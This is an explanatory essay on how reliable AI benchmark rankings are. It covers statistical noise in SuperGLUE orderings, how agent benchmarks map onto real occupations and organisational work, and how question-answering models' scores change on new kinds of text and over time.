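Most of the models Narang and colleagues trained were variants of one Transformer with about 223 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and some differed only in one mathematical function inside each layer. The models' SuperGLUE scores were therefore close. The best model scored 76.77 and the next 76.45, and nine were within 1.5 points of the top. The standard Transformer's score is uncertain because the paper gives it as 71.66 in the results table and 70.97 in the text.

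Narang and colleagues reported no margin of error for SuperGLUE. They also saved about 100 versions of each model during the final stage of training and reported the score of the version that did best on the validation items. Choosing the best version this way can raise any model's score through luck, particularly on CB, where one answer changes accuracy by almost two percentage points.

The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reports that one of the two scores on CB varied by chance across repeated training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The paper warns that such variation makes SuperGLUE averages harder to compare. Half of the 70 four-task combinations include CB. If a model's overall CB score rose by 3.2 points, its average in those combinations would rise by 0.8, more than twice the gap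 between the top two models.

The scores are so close that many different rankings would appear even if all eight tasks measured the same ability. Nine nearly tied models can fill the top three places in 504 different orders, which makes it less surprising that 70 combinations of tasks produced almost 60 of them.

A simple statistical model shows what a better analysis would need. The score of model m on task t is

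**a(m, t) = μ + α(m) + β(t) + γ(m, t) + ε(m, t)**

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's general ability, β is how easy the task is, γ is the model's particular strength or weakness on that task, and ε is luck. Since β is the same for every model, only γ and ε can make the models' ranking depend on the choice of tasks. The case for task selection bias depends on γ, but nobody can separate γ from ε with only one score for each model on each task.

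To separate them, researchers could train each model several times and draw new random samples of the items within each task. They could then estimate how many winners would appear if γ were zero and compare that number with the six observed. A simpler check is to split each task's items randomly in half. If a model is unusually good at a task, the strength should appear in both halves, whereas luck with particular items would not. The SuperGLUE re-ranking includes no such check, so it does not establish how much the choice of tasks mattered.

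### Newer models and larger tests

No published study seems to have repeated the exercise exactly, with current models and every subset of a general suite. The closest follow-up on Transformer variants is *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained 19 newer variants with 1.2 billion parameters each and tested them on 12 tasks. They also trained the unmodified model three times to measure chance variation, and its average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

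Seven of the 19 variants scored too close to the unmodified model to distinguish from it. After a correction for 19 comparisons, two of the 19 were significantly better and five were significantly worse, the worst by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues did not re-rank the variants on different subsets of tasks, but their results support the suspicion that chance determines much of the order among similar models and does not explain the serious failures.

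In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much rankings on current leaderboards depend on which problems happen to be in the test. One of these leaderboards was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems and results for 173 systems. They drew a random sample of the problems 5,000 times and ranked the systems again each time, which gave each system a range of plausible ranks. They then grouped neighbouring systems whose ranges shared at least one rank.

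Two systems tied for first with 79.2%, but each led in only about 30% of the samples. The top group contained thirteen systems. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points, more than the typical margin by which a new system took the lead in 2025. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined, the top group contained more than one model.

Their method assumes the problems were drawn at random from a larger collection, so it can show that a lead is too small to trust but cannot detect bias in how the makers chose the problems. Repeating the runs would not reveal that bias either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that rerunning coding systems on its 100 problems barely changed their scores, and that most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the benchmark.

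Other results suggest that the broad order of models is fairly stable. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzed the results of 16 systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks but only 32.0% on individual tasks. Part of that difference is expected, because averaging many tasks cancels out luck. Researchers who tested question-answering models on new kinds of text also found that the rankings stayed largely the same.

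*DashArena* (2026), a test of how well eight models build interactive data dashboards, found the same model first and the same three models at the top in all 300 random samples of 100 tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every sample contained five-sixths of the full set of 120 tasks, and all the tasks were of one kind. With samples of 25 tasks, the average Kendall correlation with the full ranking fell from 0.945 to 0.810.

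Changing the mix of material can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared several ways of sampling questions for a benchmark. A model's accuracy typically varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, depending on the method. Just over half of the comparisons showed a statistically significant change in a model's ranks, although the overall order of the leaderboard sometimes stayed roughly the same. With enough samples, even a small change can be statistically significant.

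Models that judge other models' answers provide the clearest case of a real difference between tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ranked 21 models as judges on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved by at least four places. Some of these moves mean little, because neighbouring models on MT-Bench, which uses experts' preferences between answers, were less than a point apart on average. But Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Its chance-corrected agreement with the JudgeBench labels was 0.28 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.72 for the model ranked fifth on that benchmark. A gap that wide on 350 items is very unlikely to be luck, so anyone who chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have had a poor judge of correctness.

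## Agent benchmarks compared with the work people do

SuperGLUE's tasks require a short answer about a short text. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through software. An agent might open a spreadsheet, run a calculation, and retry after an error. Companies promote agents as a way to get paid work done, so one sensible target population for these benchmarks is the work people are paid to do.

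Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. (This Wang is not the lead author of GLUE and SuperGLUE.)

### Matching tests to occupations

The comparison relies on O\*NET, a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations, grouped into 23 job families such as business and financial operations. The catalogue also describes activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information or working with computers. Wang and colleagues used 41 of these activities.

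The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the instructions for each benchmark task and the list of categories, and asked it to name every category that fitted. It found a valid job family for 91.2% of tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%.

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but only 10,288 went through this process. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers drew tasks five at a time until new batches added almost no new categories. This is a reasonable way to identify the fields a benchmark covers, but it affects the percentages. ColBench, a software-engineering benchmark, has 28% of all the tasks but only 8% of the sample. The results therefore describe the variety of benchmarks better than the total number of tasks. They also are not weighted by popularity, so SWE-bench, with 300 sampled tasks, counts no more than an obscure benchmark with as many sampled tasks.

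The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's choices. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, which would be more than 800 in total, and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. The students judged answers GPT-5 had already given. People tend to accept a plausible answer, so agreement would probably have been lower if the students had sorted the tasks from scratch.

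### Where the tasks fall

The agent benchmarks had by far the most tasks in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, although this job family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. They had very few tasks in three other job families, even though most of the work in those families is digital.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of mapped examples | Approximate number |
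|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The percentages are shares of 19,179 mapped examples. There are more examples than tasks, presumably because most tasks fitted more than one family. An error rate near 10% could not account for computing's lead, but it could easily change the legal figure, since a few dozen misplaced examples would be enough.

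Wang and colleagues also argue that benchmarks concentrate on too few activities. The two most common in the benchmarks, getting information and working with computers, account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting by each activity's importance in each job. Neither share is unusually small, because an equal split among 41 activities would give each about 2.4%. A more serious gap is that the benchmarks contain very little work with other people, which most jobs involve.

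Employment across the whole labour market is the right yardstick for an economist who wants to know how many jobs agents could do, but not for a company choosing a coding assistant. Wang and colleagues also accept that better programming can speed up work in other fields, because so much of that work depends on software.

Few benchmark tasks cover management and law, so little is known about how agents perform there; the thin coverage isn't evidence that they perform badly. Without scores from the missing tasks, nobody can tell whether any selection bias makes agents look better or worse. Sixty legal examples are also too few for a precise estimate. If an agent passed half of a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and these examples come from different benchmarks with different marking rules. Wang and colleagues add that many of the neglected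 fields have older tests of single steps, such as classifying a document. Those tests give some evidence about how agents handle parts of a job but little about how they handle a long assignment.

### Colleagues, approvals and deadlines

A test can come from the right occupation and still leave out much of what makes the job hard. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who must set the service dates of a group of workers after a merger (the dates from which their length of service counts). The calculation may be trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and a deadline may limit the order in which the employee can consult them.

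Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty, as distinct from the technical difficulty of doing a task once someone has the goal, information and authority to act. They looked for six features of organisational work in 522 prominent benchmarks. They drew these from two public indices, from papers that leading conferences had singled out, and from tests that at least two of five large AI companies had reported.

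| Feature | Benchmarks that claim to include it |
|---|---|
| Needed information is spread out, contradictory or hard to put into words | 66 (13%) |
| Conditions change during the task | 45 (9%) |
| People have different interests, or actions have consequences for the agent | 44 (8%) |
| Timing matters, for example because of a deadline or a wait for a reply | 34 (7%) |
| Somebody has the authority to decide or approve | 27 (5%) |
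| The task depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) |
| At least one of the six | 118 (23%) |

A low percentage is not always a fault, because many prominent benchmarks test mathematics or general knowledge and were never meant to resemble a workplace. Even the 23% figure overstates how often agents face office-like situations, because it includes game opponents as people with different interests. Of the 66 benchmarks in the first row, only 4 involve knowledge held by colleagues, while 25 involve conflicting sources within material the agent already has. Of the 27 with some form of authority, 11 use a written policy and only 5 require a decision from a named role such as a manager.

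The counts come from Claude Opus 5.5, which read each benchmark's paper, or a web page if there was no paper. It had to support every positive answer with a quotation. When the researchers repeated the process for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the claims. The model was therefore consistent, but its answers could still be wrong. A benchmark's tasks may also contain an approval step that its paper doesn't mention.

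Organisational features are becoming more common in benchmarks. Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 was described as having any, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Part of the increase is because agent benchmarks have recently been more likely than others to be included in the public indices.

Two of the paper's four authors, Barres and Barton, work for Mercor, and the other two are at Copenhagen Business School. Mercor supplies human experts to AI laboratories and to large companies that use AI, and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX. Investors have valued it at $10 billion. If laboratories decide that existing tests miss much of real work, they will have a reason to buy more tests and training material from companies like Mercor. This is a good reason to check the paper's coding, though not to dismiss it, and readers can use the quotations to check it. The paper's criticism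 also seems to apply to Mercor's original APEX test, in which a model receives the documents it needs and answers in a single turn.

### A broader test from a developer

GDPval, built by the model developer OpenAI, had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks in the March 2026 comparison. Its 220 public tasks covered 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%) and 58.5% of the activities. GAIA, which tests finding information, covered as many job families but less than half as many activities. All 43 benchmarks together covered only 13 job families.

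*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the US economy, whereas HELM had started from the research tracks of a language-processing conference. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product. Within those sectors, it includes 44 occupations, chosen because they have the highest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. A typical task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation that would take a professional about seven hours.

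Developers can therefore widen the selection themselves. The test also did not obviously favour its maker, since the best model in the first results was Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, a competitor. Experts judged that model's work to be as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

GDPval covers a broad range of occupations but is narrow in other respects. Its makers left out physical work and tasks that need communication between people, proprietary software, personal information or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files. Barres and colleagues found that GDPval claims none of their six features.

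One experiment suggests that these exclusions raise scores. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. This is direct evidence that GPT-5 scored higher because the tasks were fully specified, but the experiment covers only one model, from 2025.

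### The preference for checkable tasks

Wang and colleagues attribute the large amount of programming in agent benchmarks to "methodological convenience". In their view, researchers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to check. If an agent repairs software, for example, a computer can check the repair automatically by running the software's tests.

GDPval shows how much time it takes to have experts judge a model's work. Experts compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. Even then, the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

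The counts from Barres and colleagues fit this explanation too. The papers for 60% of prominent benchmarks mention at least one organisational feature, but only 23% claim to include one and 16% measure it separately. Researchers evidently know about these features but often leave them out. Barres and colleagues point out that agents are harder to measure fairly when other people can change the situation, and that models playing colleagues may be poor substitutes for real people.

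Even so, convenience is probably only part of the reason benchmarks favor programming. Wang and colleagues inferred it from how tasks are distributed across fields and did not compare how benchmarks in those fields grade answers. Other factors would produce much the same pattern. Benchmark makers are usually programmers and know what a good programming task looks like. Much code is public, while legal files and management decisions are often confidential. The few institutions that make most datasets could also choose tasks that reflect their own interests.

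Legal tasks can help tell these explanations apart, because some have answers that a computer can check, such as the last day for filing an appeal. If checkability were the main cause, agent benchmarks should contain many such tasks. They contain hardly any legal tasks, so familiarity or access to data probably matters as well.

In conference papers, Barres and colleagues found 294 non-game benchmarks that looked organisational from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 241 were described as having at least one of the six features. Researchers can evidently build such tests, but few get enough attention to become the ones that companies report and indices track.

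Marking is also getting cheaper because language models can do some of it. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, experts write a list of criteria for each APEX task, and a language model marks the answer against each one. OpenAI trained a model to imitate GDPval's graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Automated marking makes it practical to test reports and legal advice at scale, but the scores then depend on how well the model marks.

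### Current scores

Models have improved quickly on GDPval. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. Some of the gain since 2025 may come from training on similar tasks, because 220 of the benchmark's tasks are public.

Artificial Analysis, an outside organisation, now runs the same tasks with its own tools. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. None of the top 15 entries was an OpenAI model, which is further evidence that the choice of tasks did not favour OpenAI.

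These are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins is

**1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))**

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating is fixed at 1600 on this scale, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. The ratings are based only on comparisons between models, so they don't measure whether the leaders now do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reset the scale in September, so ratings from different versions of it are not comparable.

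Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, with 81.1%, on APEX, which covers investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care. The score is an average mark on the experts' criteria, not the share of assignments that a client could use without changes.

Other tests leave more room for improvement. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include a GDPval result, but it reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work across business applications, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use.

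Some of the gaps in the March comparison are already narrowing. Artificial Analysis now runs a test from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. An answer that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a significant invented fact. Artificial Analysis also runs a Google DeepMind test in which agents must read architectural drawings and engineering schematics and produce the work a professional would.

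## Question-answering models tested on new kinds of text

Reading tests show the effect of unfamiliar material more directly than agent benchmarks do, because researchers can change the text without changing the task or the rules.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, came out in 2016. Each item pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question whose answer is a run of words in the passage. By 2020 the best models scored more than 40 points above the original baseline. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) asked how much of that progress would carry over to new questions, and then to new kinds of text.

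### Rebuilding the test

For a new Wikipedia test, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, in versions from about June 2016. They built three more tests from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's and hired online workers under nearly the same conditions, with the same instructions and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. One worker wrote up to five questions about each paragraph, and at least two others answered each question.

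SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the workers' answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

In one *New York Times* passage, the writer recalls a family almost big enough to field a baseball team. The question is which sport, and the correct answer is "baseball". A model that answered "full baseball team" would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.5, but would score 0 on exact match. The F1 for each question is the highest the model's answer gets against any of the workers' answers. The model's overall F1 is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

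Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. Competitors had uploaded working programs, so the researchers could rerun each one with its original settings. Differences in elicitation therefore could not affect the comparison. The team's students and postdocs also answered about 1,000 questions from each test, after practising on 500.

| New test | Questions | Models' average loss (F1) | Models' average loss (exact match) | People's loss (F1) |
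|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.75 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 |

The models did much worse on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, while people did about as well on those as on the new Wikipedia questions. So the reviews were not much harder to understand, at least for a practised researcher.

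The mix of questions does not explain most of the drop either. Miller and colleagues scored each model on each type of answer, such as numbers and names, and recalculated its average using the mix of types in the Reddit test. This predicted a loss of two or three points, compared with the 14.0 they observed. Adjusting for differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and adjusting for the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none.

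These tests were "outside" only in their source of text. Machine-learning researchers chose the task, and the workers wrote questions at their request. Someone reading reviews to choose a kettle might have quite different questions, such as whether the complaints about the lid are typical.

### An overused test or unfamiliar text?

Developers had been comparing their models on SQuAD for almost four years. Even if they never saw the test answers, they could keep the changes that raised the score and drop those that didn't, gradually fitting their models to one particular set of questions. A lower score on Amazon reviews could come from this overuse or from the change of text. Miller and colleagues split the difference between the scores into three parts:

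**old score − new score = effect of overuse + effect of the new text + luck in drawing the new questions**

The new Wikipedia test makes it possible to separate the effects of overuse, luck and a change in text. Its articles come from the same list and period as the originals, so the text should have almost no effect on scores. Luck changes a typical model's score by only about 0.6 points either way. The average loss of 1.5 points on this test is therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of overuse, and most of the 17.4 points lost on Amazon reviews must come from the change in text.

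Each extra point on the old test went with 0.92 points on the new one, all the way up the leaderboard. If overuse of the old test were serious, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most, and the gains at the top should have shrunk or vanished on the new questions. The top model, XLNet, lost 2.7 points, compared with 0.7 for a much weaker one. But people also lost 2.7 points, so some of the new questions were probably less clear. When the researchers removed faulty questions and answers from part of the new Wikipedia test, models gained 0.86 points on average.

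Contamination was easier to spot. Three models did suspiciously well on SQuAD's public development questions, which come with answers, compared with its hidden test. Their developers had trained them on the public questions.

### The models keep their order

The best evidence against alarm is that the models that did well on SQuAD also did well on the other texts.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | SQuAD rank | Amazon rank |
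|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 1 | 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 67 | 65 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 93 | 95 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | | |

A straight-line relationship with SQuAD scores accounts for 97% of the variation in models' scores on the *New York Times* test and 89% on the Amazon test. Each additional point on SQuAD corresponded to 1.36 more points on the Amazon test. Years of competition on Wikipedia passages had therefore also produced models that were much better at answering questions about product reviews, though presumably few of their developers had aimed for this.

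The agreement is less reassuring for anyone choosing between the top models. XLNet was first on SQuAD by 0.2 points but was 4.0 points behind XLNet-123 on Amazon reviews. It also lost almost 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times* test, far more than similar models. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether any model is good enough to use. A shop that expected the 95% shown on the leaderboard would have got a much lower score.

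### A straight line between two scores

The fit is even better after a transformation called the probit, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The probit of 90% is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Equal steps on this scale correspond to smaller and smaller gains in percentage points as scores approach 100%. If "inside" is a model's accuracy on the familiar test and "outside" its accuracy on the new one, the line is

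**probit(outside) = a × probit(inside) + b**

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model's accuracy changes as follows.

| Inside accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | Outside accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

These values are close to a real case. Miller and colleagues found a slope of 0.95 for the Amazon reviews, and the scores in the table above imply that b was about −0.5. (F1 is not quite the same as accuracy, but it behaves similarly here.) A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the familiar test gains nine points on the new one. Better models therefore lose fewer points, even though every model moves the same distance on the probit scale.

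As long as a is positive, models exactly on the line keep their order. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in image recognition, using more than 3,000 trained models. Among 1,060 models that sort small pictures into ten classes, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in (transformed) accuracy on a rebuilt test. Among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, each scored on the region where it did worst, the line accounted for 98.4%. Old and new designs fell on the same lines, as did models trained on different amounts of the same data.

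*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a simple theory. Suppose there are two classes of items, each described by d numbers. The numbers vary around one average for the first class and the opposite average for the second, in a bell curve. A model draws a flat boundary between the classes, and the probit of its accuracy is then a ratio of signal to noise, meaning how far the averages lie from the boundary divided by the spread of the items. If new data multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also move the averages in a random direction, then

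**probit(outside) = (α / γ) × probit(inside) + a small random term**

The random term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because when the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any particular model's boundary. This explains why very different models could fall on one line. But the theory predicts a line with b close to zero, so it does not explain the value of −0.5 for Amazon reviews.

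The line also provides a fairer way to measure how well a model copes with new data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined "effective robustness" as a model's outside accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its inside accuracy:

**effective robustness = outside accuracy − β(inside accuracy)**

Here β is the line, converted back to percentages. In the worked example, a model with 90% inside and 82% outside has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model with 95% inside and 87% outside has none, although it is more accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness did not lift models above the line on natural changes in the images. Training on larger and more varied collections sometimes did. One such model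 gained 2.1 points, but another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line.

### Where the line fails

Medical images are a worrying exception. *Accuracy on the Line* tests models that look for tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals barely predicted accuracy at a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

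Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the linear fit, which then accounted for only 44% of the variation. This figure rose to 93%, as the bell-curve theory predicts, when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

The relationship can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher inside scores sometimes had lower outside scores. In such cases, developers who discard every model with a mediocre inside score would unknowingly discard the models with the best outside scores. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features of the data can be enough to cause a reversal. Shortcuts that work only on the familiar data can also cause one, because models that rely on them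 more will do better inside and worse outside. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), data with misleading shortcuts produced a bend that remained after the probit transformation, while data without them produced a straight line.

A test can also make progress look sudden if its items were chosen because one model got them wrong. Taori and colleagues included a set of photographs that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to chance on these photographs, while scores rose steeply among stronger models.

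Researchers chose all these dataset pairs, often because they were available or interesting. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the changes that users encounter, so the number of published successes and failures does not show how often the line holds in practice.

### From trained readers to general language models

The models in the SQuAD replications were all trained on SQuAD's own training questions. Most people now ask a general language model directly, sometimes with a few examples in the prompt. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches by testing more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question sets, including the four rebuilt ones.

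Among models fully trained on SQuAD, scores on SQuAD and on other texts followed one line, regardless of the models' design or size. Models that received only a prompt followed a higher line, meaning they did better on the other texts than fully trained models with the same SQuAD score. The best fully trained model beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other texts. SQuAD scores could rank models within each group but were misleading for comparing models across groups. Additional SQuAD training also made general models more specialised. Their effective robustness fell when the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

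In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to five language tasks with a benchmark called BOSS. Each task has one dataset for training and three from other sources for testing. The results for reading depended heavily on the choice of text.

| Test (F1) | Material | Small model trained on SQuAD | OpenAI's text-davinci-003, without examples |
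|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 93.1 | 83.7 |
| AdversarialQA | Questions written to fool models | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 63.8 | 54.8 |
| SearchQA | Quiz questions with search results | 37.5 | 63.7 |

The general model did better on two of the three outside tests, but the small model kept its lead on news.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the size and training of smaller models to see how inside and outside scores moved together. Most commonly, the two rose together in a straight line. On AdversarialQA, outside scores rose slowly and then quickly as inside scores improved. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, outside scores fell before they rose, perhaps because models first learned to look for shared words. On abusive comments that the researchers had altered to fool a model, outside scores kept falling as inside scores rose.

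BOSS overstates how poorly models usually perform on new text, because its creators favored datasets that caused large drops in performance. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews. It averaged about 57% on the three outside datasets that Yuan and colleagues chose for sentiment analysis, but about 93% on the three they left out. Two of the omitted datasets were easier partly because they had no neutral category. Choosing difficult datasets is sensible if the aim is to give researchers problems to work on, but the average score on the chosen three is a poor estimate of how a model would perform on ordinary reviews.

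### Causes that nobody recorded

To predict the drop in score on new text without labelling any of it, researchers usually give more weight to the familiar items that resemble the new ones, then recalculate the score. Miller and colleagues did a simple version of this with answer types and predicted only a small part of the drop on Reddit. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, explain why such estimates can be too optimistic. The weights can reflect only differences that the method detects in the text, so they miss facts about the writers and labellers, and anything in the text that the method's numerical summary leaves out.

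Lin and colleagues add an allowance for these missing causes:

**worst plausible loss = adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν**

"Loss" here is a measure of error. σ and ν are calculated from the data. σ is larger when the recorded features predict the model's errors poorly, and ν is larger when the old and new texts differ more in those features. The other three terms describe the missing causes. C_Y is how much they would help explain the errors, C_D is how much they would help explain the difference between the texts, and ρ is how closely those two effects are correlated.

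One test evaluated GPT-4.1 on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems and two rewritten versions. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The usual adjustment overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, and by more when the reasoning had changed. GPT-4.1 had probably seen the original problems in training, so contamination may be one of the causes the adjustment leaves out.

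The formula is more useful for explaining an unexpectedly bad result than for predicting one, because nobody can measure ρ, C_Y or C_D without labels for the new text. In the mathematics experiment, Lin and colleagues knew the true scores and increased the allowance until it matched them. Without those scores, a user has to guess the allowance by analogy, for example by hiding some recorded features and seeing how much the estimate changes.

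### Shift over time

A benchmark can also become unrepresentative as it ages. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated material, including patents, legal citations and medical abstracts. The older the test material, the worse it predicted a model's score on the next year's material. On a coding benchmark, 12-month-old results predicted the next month's score with more than twice the error of one-month-old results.

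Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in two current models, the Sol and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both did better on questions about recent news articles than about older ones, but worse at predicting citations in recent scientific papers than in older ones. In each case, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Newer text is not always harder, so a user can't correct an old score by subtracting a standard amount.

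Most benchmarks pool all their items into one average. Using only the latest year's score instead reduced the average prediction error by about a third. Methods that took the past trend into account also roughly halved how often the user would have picked a model more than two points worse than the best.

One finding from Thomas and colleagues supports the view that scores change more than rankings. When they used only the latest month's results, their predictions improved but their choice of model did not. All the models had shared much of the error, so removing it did not change their order. But they also found reversals, including between large and small versions of the same model and between open models and leading commercial ones.

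### Does one general factor explain most scores?

If models have something like a general ability, an unfamiliar task should usually rank them in a familiar order. Researchers look for this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all had the same correlation r with one another, this first component's share of the variation would be

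**(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K**

With 12 unrelated benchmarks the share would be 8%, and with a correlation of 0.79 it would be 81%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.79 between them. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 entries with a full set of scores. Some models appeared more than once, with different amounts of reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models, but its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so it is only partly independent of Zhu's analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers creative tasks, found a single factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variation across 83 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of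 G in AGI*, puts the usual figure in tests of people at 40% to 60%.

Part of the models' general factor is progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample of old and new models will show strong correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After the effect of date was removed, the factor still accounted for 59.6% of the variation that benchmarks share, down from 74.5%.

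Krakauer suggests that the factor has weakened since models began to specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. But the second group had only four models, so one unusual model could have caused the change.

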